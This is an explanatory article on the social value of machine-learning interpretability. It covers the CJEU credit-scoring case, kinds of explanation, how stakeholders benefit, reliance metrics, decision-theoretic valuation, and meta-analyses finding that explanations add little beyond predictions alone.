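# The social value of interpretability in machine learning

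## What interpretability means and whom it is meant to help

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from data instead of from a programmer's instructions. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets credit, who has a disease and who stays in detention. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning people cannot understand how they work, either because the models are too complex or because their owners keep the workings secret. A large research field called explainable AI (XAI) tries to make models understandable. Many researchers, lawmakers and companies believe this would benefit society as well as the models' users.

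In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was supposedly too low. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit checks. Her credit score was actually good, according to a post on a consumer-law blog, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet Austria withheld the details as a trade secret, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

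An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in a case about a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled on what the company had to tell her, as summarized in the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

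Others could also gain from understanding that assessment, including the operator, which may have turned away a customer who would have paid. If the assessment contained a mistake, Dun & Bradstreet's engineers would want to find it, and data protection officials would want to know whether the assessment treats other people the same way. But an explanation that helps an engineer would probably be useless to the customer.

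### Kinds of interpretability

Secrecy was the obstacle in the Austrian case, and a court can sometimes remove it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes secrecy from two problems that remain after disclosure. A model can be inscrutable, meaning that people can inspect it freely and still not understand it. It can also be nonintuitive, meaning that people can understand its rule, but the statistical relationship behind the rule makes no sense to them. Most technical work on interpretability deals with inscrutability.

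The most direct remedy is an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow without help. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 60 points, subtracts 15 for each late payment, adds 5 for each year the applicant's oldest account has been open, and lends to anyone who reaches 70. An applicant with two late payments and a six-year-old account ends on 60 − 30 + 30 = 60 and gets no loan, and anyone can do the arithmetic to see why. Some real credit scores are similar. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American scoring company, uses logistic regression (a method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability) and gives interpretability as a reason.

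However, even simple types of model can be hard to follow. In the strictest sense that Lipton considers, a person must be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails that test, and a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Weights that look meaningful can also mislead. For example, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

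Developers often choose black-box models because they expect better predictions, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simpler models sometimes do just as well. To understand a black box, they can use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. One common form, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to an output. For the imaginary lender, the scores would be −30 for late payments and +30 for account age. Nobody can read these scores directly off a large neural network, so the method has to estimate them. One technique fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case and uses that model's weights as the scores. Another, used for images, calculates how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel and displays the results as a heatmap. Lipton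 warns that such a map holds only locally, so changing one pixel may produce a very different map.

Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, with one late payment instead of two, the applicant would have had 75 points and got the loan. Selbst and Barocas describe the geometry behind a version that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed. Each of the *n* inputs is one dimension, so every applicant is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, with a boundary between the refused and the accepted. The counterfactual is the nearest point on the accepted side. To find it, somebody has to choose how to measure distance. The same applicant would also have got the loan with an account two years older, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether that is a bigger change than one fewer late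 payment.

A post-hoc method works from outside the model's reasoning, so its explanation can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Lipton mentions a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's explanations can sound plausible without describing how the first model chose.

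Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers, called features, that correspond to something a person would recognise. In one of Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, they found a feature that becomes strongly active when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. The aim is to learn how a model works, as one can by reading a points-based score, even though nobody designed the model to be readable.

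Philosophers have complained that discussions of interpretability run several ideas together. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a complete account of a network's calculations already explains its output, and that added complexity makes the explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people understand more easily. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction when it declined to accept an algorithm alone as an answer to the Austrian customer. The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks the search for definitions is misguided because it limits the remedies for opacity to making models more transparent.

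### Who is supposed to benefit

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people concerned into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. A user makes decisions with the model's help, as a doctor or loan officer might. An affected party, or decision subject, is the person the decision is about. A deployer is someone like the hospital manager who buys the system. One person can fall into several groups. Two more groups matter for the benefit to society: scientists who hope to learn from a model, and the public that lives under the institutions using it.

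The claims that interpretability helps these people all involve the same three steps: an explanation produces understanding, the understanding changes what somebody does, and the change leads to a better outcome.

| Who | What they would understand | What they would do | Claimed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | When the model is likely to be wrong | Follow it when it is right, override it when it is wrong | Better decisions |
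| Developer | Which inputs the model depends on | Correct the data or retrain the model | Fewer faults in use |
| Decision subject | Why the decision went against them | Contest it, or take steps towards a different one | Errors put right, a second chance |
| Regulator | Whether the model breaks a rule | Demand changes or impose a penalty | Lawful and fair treatment |
| Scientist | What pattern the model has found | Test the pattern by experiment | New knowledge |
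| Public | Who gains and who bears the risks | Debate the system and hold officials to account | Legitimate institutions |

Interpretability can help developers anticipate a model's failures. A textbook chapter, *Importance of Interpretability*, imagines a self-driving car with a system that detects cyclists. If engineers learn that the system depends mainly on seeing two wheels, they can think of a bicycle whose side bags hide part of the wheels, and test for it before anyone gets hurt. Interpretability helps scientists less directly. A model learns associations, and an association between two things may come from a third that nobody recorded, so a scientist can take at most a hypothesis from the model.

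One explanation will rarely serve everybody in the table. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes regulators and auditors who want formal, rigorous documentation, which may clash with the simplicity that end users want and the efficiency that developers care about. *GFGE* (2026) notes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need. Sometimes nobody needs much explanation. The textbook's examples are film recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, and software that reads addresses on envelopes, which has been used successfully for years.

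### Where the chain can break

Langer and colleagues propose a more general version of this chain, with understanding at its centre, and add that context affects every step after the explanation. They found more than a hundred publications that call for explainability to serve some aim, such as safety or user satisfaction, but most only assert that explainability helps achieve it.

The first link, from explanation to understanding, fails if the explanation is unfaithful or the recipient cannot make sense of it. It can also fail because, as Selbst and Barocas point out, people given the reasons for one decision tend to assume that the same reasons govern similar cases, which may not be true in a complex model. Letting people experiment with the inputs does not always prevent this mistake. Someone who moves a few sliders and watches a credit score change will probably settle on the simplest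 rule that fits what they saw and wrongly feel reassured that they understand the model.

Even real understanding of a decision may change nothing. The imaginary applicant now knows that two late payments led to the rejection but cannot undo them. A loan officer may see that a score is wrong but lack the authority to overrule it. *Position* (2026), a call for firmer foundations in explainability research, notes that explanations without any control can simply frustrate people. When a rule is nonintuitive, a regulator can know exactly what it is without knowing whether it is justified. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2024) raise all of these points against laws that would require explanations. They argue that current methods often cannot guide action, show the actual reasons for a decision or support moral and legal judgments.

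Finally, people can use an explanation to change a model's prediction without improving the outcome it predicts. Lipton describes how borrowers raise their credit rating by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This lowers their debt ratio but does not change their ability to repay, so the score becomes a worse predictor. The borrower gains from the explanation and the lender loses, so whether society benefits depends on whose outcome one counts.

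Langer and colleagues distinguish knowing whether a system has a property from the system actually having it. An official may learn from an explanation that a hiring model is unfair, but the model remains just as unfair until someone with the power to change it does so.

### Conflicting motives

In 2016, Lipton criticised the habit of praising interpretability without saying which of these benefits is meant. He reviewed the machine learning literature and found the motives for interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant". He grouped them under five headings: trust, the discovery of causes, reliable performance in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. He suggested that in all five cases people ask for interpretations because they want something from a model that it wasn't trained to do, since developers usually train models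 only to predict well on test data. For example, a hiring model should find productive employees and also be legal and ethical, but nobody knows how to write ethics into the quantity that training optimises.

Trust is an example of how loosely the goals of interpretability are defined. If trust means confidence that a model predicts well, good test results should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, a person may get that from an explanation that serves no other purpose. It might also mean confidence that the model serves the right goal, which accuracy does not guarantee. A model that forecasts crime may predict well and still help to keep police concentrated in neighbourhoods they already over-police.

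Some aims also conflict. A developer who picks a transparent model to win doctors' trust may give up predictive power that would have helped patients. A method tuned to produce explanations that people like may produce misleading ones, while a person contesting a decision needs accurate ones. Lipton asked only that anyone who claims interpretability say which kind they mean, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation name its objective and show that the explanation achieves it.

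A year later, Lipton (2017) returned to the subject in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* The title quotes an imaginary colleague who insists that no doctor will take a diagnosis from a neural network without reasons. Lipton replied that hardly anyone had asked the doctors. He wanted to know what each stakeholder would not accept, what they wanted instead, and whether the technology could supply it. If borrowers want a decision-maker that understands what a loan is, no explanation of a model trained only to predict repayment will satisfy them. He was equally impatient with people who dismiss the demand for interpretability because humans cannot explain themselves either. People give one another useful reasons for what they do, even though nobody can inspect the workings of a brain.

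### Understanding as a means and as an end

Every benefit in the table is something that understanding helps achieve, but some writers also value understanding for its own sake. Selbst and Barocas list three reasons for wanting explanations: they let people act, they help people judge whether a decision was justified, and they respect people's autonomy and dignity. The last reason draws on the fear in Kafka's *The Trial*, where a faceless bureaucracy decides a man's fate and he never learns why. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, similarly argues that systems nobody can explain can be dehumanising, whatever their results. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has inherent value but doubt that this value can guide policy by itself, because it is hard to quantify, does not automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness, and does little to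 show which kind of explanation people should get.

The question has become more pressing as AI systems have begun to produce results that need no human correction. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) starts from the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's system generated and the company released in October 2026. Even when a computer can check a proof, a person may want to understand it out of curiosity. People would also still have to work out what they want and how to govern themselves together. Zhu and colleagues class these as practical uses of understanding that do not depend on catching the machine's mistakes.

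If understanding is valuable in itself, an experiment in which explanations fail to improve decisions does not show that people don't need them. But the explanations still have to be true. Zhu and colleagues point out that an explanation can satisfy its recipient and be false, and a customer who is satisfied with a false explanation of why she was refused has not been treated with much dignity.

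## How the benefit of an explanation is measured

Researchers can measure whether people understand an explanation, whether they act on it, or whether the outcome improves. They can also measure the explanation without involving people, which is far faster. A computer can score thousands of heatmaps in a day, while an experiment with practising doctors can take months.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. A researcher scores the explanation against a formal definition, for example by counting the inputs it mentions, with fewer being better. In human-grounded evaluation, people (often lay people) do a simplified task. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Each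 level costs more to run than the one before, but the earlier levels depend on the later ones, because a formal score is good evidence only once experiments have shown that people do better with higher-scoring explanations.

Few papers get beyond the first level. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested anything on people. The true share is probably higher, since the search missed papers that tested their methods on people but didn't use one of those phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences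 found that one in five had tested with users.

### Computed properties

Faithfulness is one property that researchers try to compute. Take the imaginary lender whose scoring rule subtracts 15 points for each late payment. If an attribution method assigns a 30-point loss to an applicant's two late payments, a researcher can set the late payments to zero, run the model again and see whether the score rises by 30. The same test gives less clear results in a large neural network because the inputs interact. Researchers also compute robustness. An explanation is robust if a tiny change in the input does not produce a completely different explanation.

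A test of faithfulness can show that an explanation misdescribes the model, but not that anyone benefits from an accurate one. A full list of a network's calculations would be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) call faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. It seems clear that faithfulness is insufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on the purpose, since some users may need only a rough simplification.

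### Ratings

The easiest way to involve people is to ask for their opinion. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128 papers that tested with people, the researchers simply asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought something was explainable. Others had participants choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part.

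Better questionnaires ask about trust, satisfaction or perceived understanding, but these attitudes can differ from behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if people reported their behaviour perfectly, their reports would not show whether they were right to follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show this either.

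### Predicting the model

Simulatability is how well a person can use what they have learned about a model to predict its output. Unlike a rating, the prediction can be checked against a right answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to produce a different one.

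In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. They recruited 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments, and most participants had help from a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. For the ordinary apartments, the models' rounded predictions were identical, so only the presentation differed. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price.

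People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its outputs best. However, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-input black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were. They also reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. The other two results held up. Testing simulatability can therefore show that an explanation helped people understand a model, but not that understanding it changed their decisions.

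A more demanding test is whether people can tell where a model goes wrong. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened a bicycle-rental forecasting model by training it on too little data, then asked 42 people to identify the conditions in which it made large errors. Participants chose correctly about 33% of the time, against 17% for random guessing. Their own forecasts missed by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121. The results don't show how much the explanations contributed, because everyone in this preliminary experiment saw them and also practised on cases where they learned the true number of rentals.

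### Reliance

To measure how far advice moves someone, a researcher needs to know what the person thought beforehand. Weight of advice compares the two:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone values an apartment at $800,000, learns that the model predicts $1,000,000 and settles on $950,000. The weight of advice is 150,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.75. A person who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its prediction scores 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that looking only at the final estimate would be misleading, because someone who ends up close to the model may have started there. But weight of advice doesn't show whether the person was right to move toward the model's prediction.

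For yes-or-no decisions, many researchers count how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this can't separate good judgment from coincidence, since a person may accept correct advice only because they already agreed with it. They ask participants to decide, then show the advice, then let them decide again. They drop the cases in which the first decision and the advice agree, which leaves four possibilities:

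| First decision | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct resistance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two rates follow, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as ratios of counts:

rate of correctly switching = correct switches ÷ all cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right

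rate of correctly resisting = correct resistances ÷ all cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong

For example, a loan officer handles 100 applications with advice from a model. In 20 of them the officer is wrong at first and the model is right, and the officer switches in 15, so the officer's relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.75. In another 10 the officer is right at first and the model is wrong, and the officer resists the advice in 4, which gives a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.4. The officer gains 15 correct decisions from the advice and loses 6, for a net gain of 9. An officer who always followed the model would have gained 20 and lost 10, for a net gain of 10.

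An explanation can make people better at accepting correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples as explanations switched correctly more often than people who saw which inputs mattered. They also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6%. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

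A single overall score can hide whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, because when advice is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations made them better at telling good advice from bad.

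Researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach and ten used Schemmer's rates of switching and resisting. The other two measured how much the AI's influence improved or worsened decisions. When a person and a model are both wrong and the person sticks with the wrong answer, the older approach counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer's leaves it out. Two experiments could therefore report different amounts of overreliance for the same behaviour.

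Asking people for a first decision may also change what they do next. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices before showing them the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that people noticed an apartment's odd features when they had to value it alone. A loan officer who sees the model's score on opening a file might not notice the odd features of the application.

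### Counting what a decision is worth

Reliance rates weight all mistakes equally, but missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Guo and colleagues address this with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They first specify a decision task, which consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before any evidence arrives, and a utility, or score, for each combination of action and state.

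Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. If 30% of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else, ordering a biopsy has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Not ordering one scores 0.5, so the doctor should never order one.

Now suppose the doctor gets a signal that is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and negative for 90% of patients without it. The signal will be positive for 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of patients. Of these, 0.24 ÷ 0.31 = 77.4% have the disease, so a biopsy is now the better choice. The other 69% of patients get a negative result and no biopsy. Expected utility is then:

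0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.585

The value of information is the increase in expected utility over the best decision without the signal, here 0.585 − 0.50 = 0.085. A perfect test would raise expected utility to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, a gain of 0.15, so the signal provides a little over half of the possible gain.

The signal's value depends on the utilities. Suppose a patient dreads needless procedures so much that having no biopsy gets a utility of 0.8. A biopsy is then worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 80%. Even after a positive result the probability is only 77.4%, so the signal never changes the decision and its value is zero, although it is as accurate as before. When people can't agree on the utilities, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of them and reporting the worst case.

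### What an explanation can add

A typical method computes an explanation from the model's inputs and its prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both, and who knows how often patients with each combination of inputs and prediction have the disease, can already draw every conclusion about the patient that the explanation supports. Guo and colleagues use the same calculation to prove that adding the explanation leaves this reasoner's expected utility unchanged. For the same reason, the prediction adds nothing if the reasoner already has all of the model's inputs.

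A heatmap drawn over an X-ray, for instance, contains no evidence of disease that was not in the X-ray. It may still help doctors, because they are not ideal reasoners. It could draw their attention to a shadow they had overlooked, or help them judge whether to accept the prediction, if they can compare the highlighted area with where they would have looked themselves. The proof implies that any benefit must come from making up for a limitation in the person. Someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model cannot judge the heatmap and would need a direct statement, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

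The proof assumes that the reasoner can see the inputs. A person who sees only the explanation can learn something about the patient from it.

Guo and colleagues use the ideal reasoner as a benchmark for people. They define three values, each of which is a difference between two expected utilities:

| Value of an explanation | Calculation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal reasoner with the inputs, minus ideal reasoner without them | How much anyone could gain from using the case information well |
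| Human-complementary | Ideal reasoner with the inputs, minus ideal reasoner who sees only people's unaided decisions | How much of that gain people are not already getting |
| Behavioural | People with the explanation, minus people without it | How much the explanation actually helped |

The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation. It shows whether the task leaves room for an explanation to help, which a researcher can check before recruiting participants. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated it at about 0.12 for their biopsy example, roughly a quarter of what a doctor would score without any information about the patient. They can also calculate how much an explanation reveals by itself, or how much it adds to people's unaided decisions.

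Only the behavioural value requires an experiment with explanations, and random assignment makes it a causal estimate. The benchmark is hard to estimate because every X-ray is different, and a naive calculation would let the ideal reasoner memorise the right answer for each one. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases, so the benchmark depends partly on how they group them.

### Two experiments reanalysed

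Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with help from a model. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Heatmaps highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar reviews shown as examples raised it by 8.

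Real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges for the two overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information real heatmaps gave about the model. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to follow a model that was better than they were at spotting deception. An experimenter who compared real heatmaps only with no heatmaps would have attributed the whole gain to the explanation.

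The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points, and some lowered it slightly. In nearly every case, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that a researcher who had run these calculations first would have predicted the disappointing result. That seems plausible, but they already knew the result when they did the analysis. Correctly predicting the outcomes of new experiments would be stronger evidence for the framework.

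Measuring an explanation's benefit can also help show why the explanation falls short. In a third test, a language model stood in for the human judge and had to decide whether another model had learned from toxic comments. It was given descriptions of one to five of that model's internal features. The theoretical value of the descriptions stopped rising after three features, but the judge still performed well below the benchmark with five. The judge was failing to use information it already had, so training the judge might have helped more than lengthening the explanation. The test did not show whether human judges would behave the same way.

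### Experiments in which nobody could know the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers should judge participants' decisions against the best decisions the participants could have made with the information they had. By this standard, taking an umbrella after a forecast of an 80% chance of rain was probably sensible, even if the day stayed dry.

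Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They learn that the model is 80% accurate and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but they don't learn how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means. One group also sees explanations and follows wrong predictions more often, so the experimenters conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues object that even a rational participant couldn't have worked out which flights to book. The experimenters could fix this by stating the probability that each prediction is correct, given both the flight's details and the prediction.

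This problem is common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments published between 2018 and 2021 and found that their standard applied to 39 of them. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one version of the experiment. Only seven clearly scored participants by the same rule used to reward them.

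These experiments can still show that an explanation helps people make more accurate decisions, as long as researchers choose at random who receives it. But researchers can't conclude from this that the people without the explanation reasoned badly.

The criticism also applies to the rate of correctly resisting advice. If a model is right more often than a person and its errors follow no pattern the person could detect, the person does best by always following it. Their resistance rate is then zero, which looks like total overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues recognise this and intend their rates for tasks where many of the model's errors are systematic, so people have a chance of spotting them.

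Real decisions can be underspecified too. Loan officers, for example, rarely know the exact probability that a score is wrong. Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers may want to study how people cope with such situations, but researchers can then only describe people's behaviour, not grade it. When an experiment specifies the problem, researchers can investigate where people went wrong. Participants might have started with the wrong probabilities, misread the display, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or drawn the right conclusion and chosen badly anyway.

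### Outcomes in the field

Even well-designed experiments usually test explanations on people who are unlike the intended users. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers. An online worker paid a few dollars to predict whether loans will be repaid lacks a loan officer's knowledge and has much less to lose from a wrong prediction. Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

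The most direct evidence therefore comes from application-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention software that gives students homework hints, which researchers can judge by the students' later test results. They also recommend comparing a system's explanations with ones that people write, since users might otherwise get an explanation from a colleague. To separate the explanation's effect from the model's, researchers would have to give some users only the model's predictions.

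In the field, however, the right answer is often unknown. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the patient had the disease, and a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers who count only the cases with known outcomes may get biased results, because the decisions they are studying determined which outcomes became known.

### Benefits that these measures leave out

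Reliance rates and decision theory both require a correct answer to score people against. A customer who wants to know why a company refused her a phone contract may care about being treated with respect, which has no correct answer. Hullman and colleagues set aside seven of their 46 experiments because these dealt only with perceptions, such as whether a decision seemed fair, or with personal taste and emotion. They also acknowledge that people do some things for their own sake, such as voting to feel like a good citizen, and that their framework doesn't cover experiments designed to study such motives.

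The measures also focus on individual decisions by the person using the model. An experiment that ends when a loan officer approves or refuses an application would not record benefits outside that decision. For example, an explanation might let a rejected applicant correct an error months later, or lead to a newspaper story that makes a lender change its policy. A lender might also build its model more carefully if it knows it will have to explain its decisions.

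Ratings are better evidence of some of these benefits than of decision quality. The obvious way to find out whether people feel respected is to ask them, although a researcher would also have to check that the explanation was faithful.

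## Whether explanations improve decisions: the pooled evidence

Suppose loan officers judge 65% of applications correctly by themselves, 75% with a model's predictions, and 76% when each prediction comes with an explanation. The officers with explanations did 11 percentage points better than the unaided officers, but ten of those points came from the predictions and one from the explanations. To measure what explanations contribute, researchers have to compare people who have both predictions and explanations with people who have only the predictions.

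Many experiments lack that second group. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) tested Prescience, a system that predicts when a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low. It shows the risk and the factors that raise or lower it, such as a high body mass index or a drop in the volume of each breath. Five anaesthesiologists watched replayed data from past operations and rated the risk, with Prescience's help in some cases but not in others.

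The researchers scored the ratings by how often a case in which oxygen fell got a higher rating than a case in which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. When predicting the next five minutes of an operation, the doctors scored 0.66 unaided and 0.78 with Prescience, while Prescience alone scored 0.81. Doctors who moved away from its estimate were more likely to be wrong than right. Since no doctor saw the predictions without the explanations, the whole gain could have come from the predictions alone.

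The experiment tested only whether doctors could predict low oxygen, but the explanations may help doctors prevent it. A doctor who learns that shallow breaths are raising the risk can do something about them, and Lundberg and colleagues calculate that about 20% of the predicted risk depends on drugs and settings the anaesthesiologist controls.

The choice of comparison can also affect a review's conclusions. Two reviews from 2026 counted studies of explanations in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found improved diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies, most of which compared doctors before and after they got AI help. In one of these successes, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but that gain includes any contribution from the AI's predictions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted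 decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six, and in two led doctors to perform worse than they did with AI that gave no explanations.

### Explanations against predictions alone

A meta-analysis is more informative than a count of successes because it averages effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise studies. The effect size is usually a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

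The most directly relevant meta-analysis is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which covers 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks, in which each answer is either right or wrong. People with a model and its explanations outperformed unaided people, with an effect size of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Compared with people who had only the model, their advantage was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants.

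If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is just under one point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers problems such as unclear randomisation and the removal of participants after the experiment had begun. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The riskier the studies, the larger the benefit they reported:

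| Studies included | Benefit over the model alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Without the four high-risk studies, the average benefit is no longer statistically significant. The interval for the 0.11 includes zero, although Haag describes the result as significant. The low-risk studies are compatible with no benefit or a small one, and they make a large average benefit unlikely, at least for tasks like these.

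Schemmer and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier from only nine articles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that explained predictions helped people, but no more than predictions alone.

The average effect was close to zero, and explanations seem to have helped slightly or not at all in most of these experiments, rather than helping a lot in some and doing a lot of harm in others. Haag found some variation beyond what chance would produce, but most of it came from five unusual results among 68. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent.

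The kind of explanation made no detectable difference. Feature attributions had an average benefit of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The last two estimates are imprecise (the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21), so one kind could still be somewhat better than another. Haag suspects that the benefit depends on how well an explanation suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone learning how a system behaves but distract someone sorting cases quickly. Haag couldn't test whether the accuracy of the predictions or the validity of the explanations mattered, because most of the studies didn't report them or differed too little in them.

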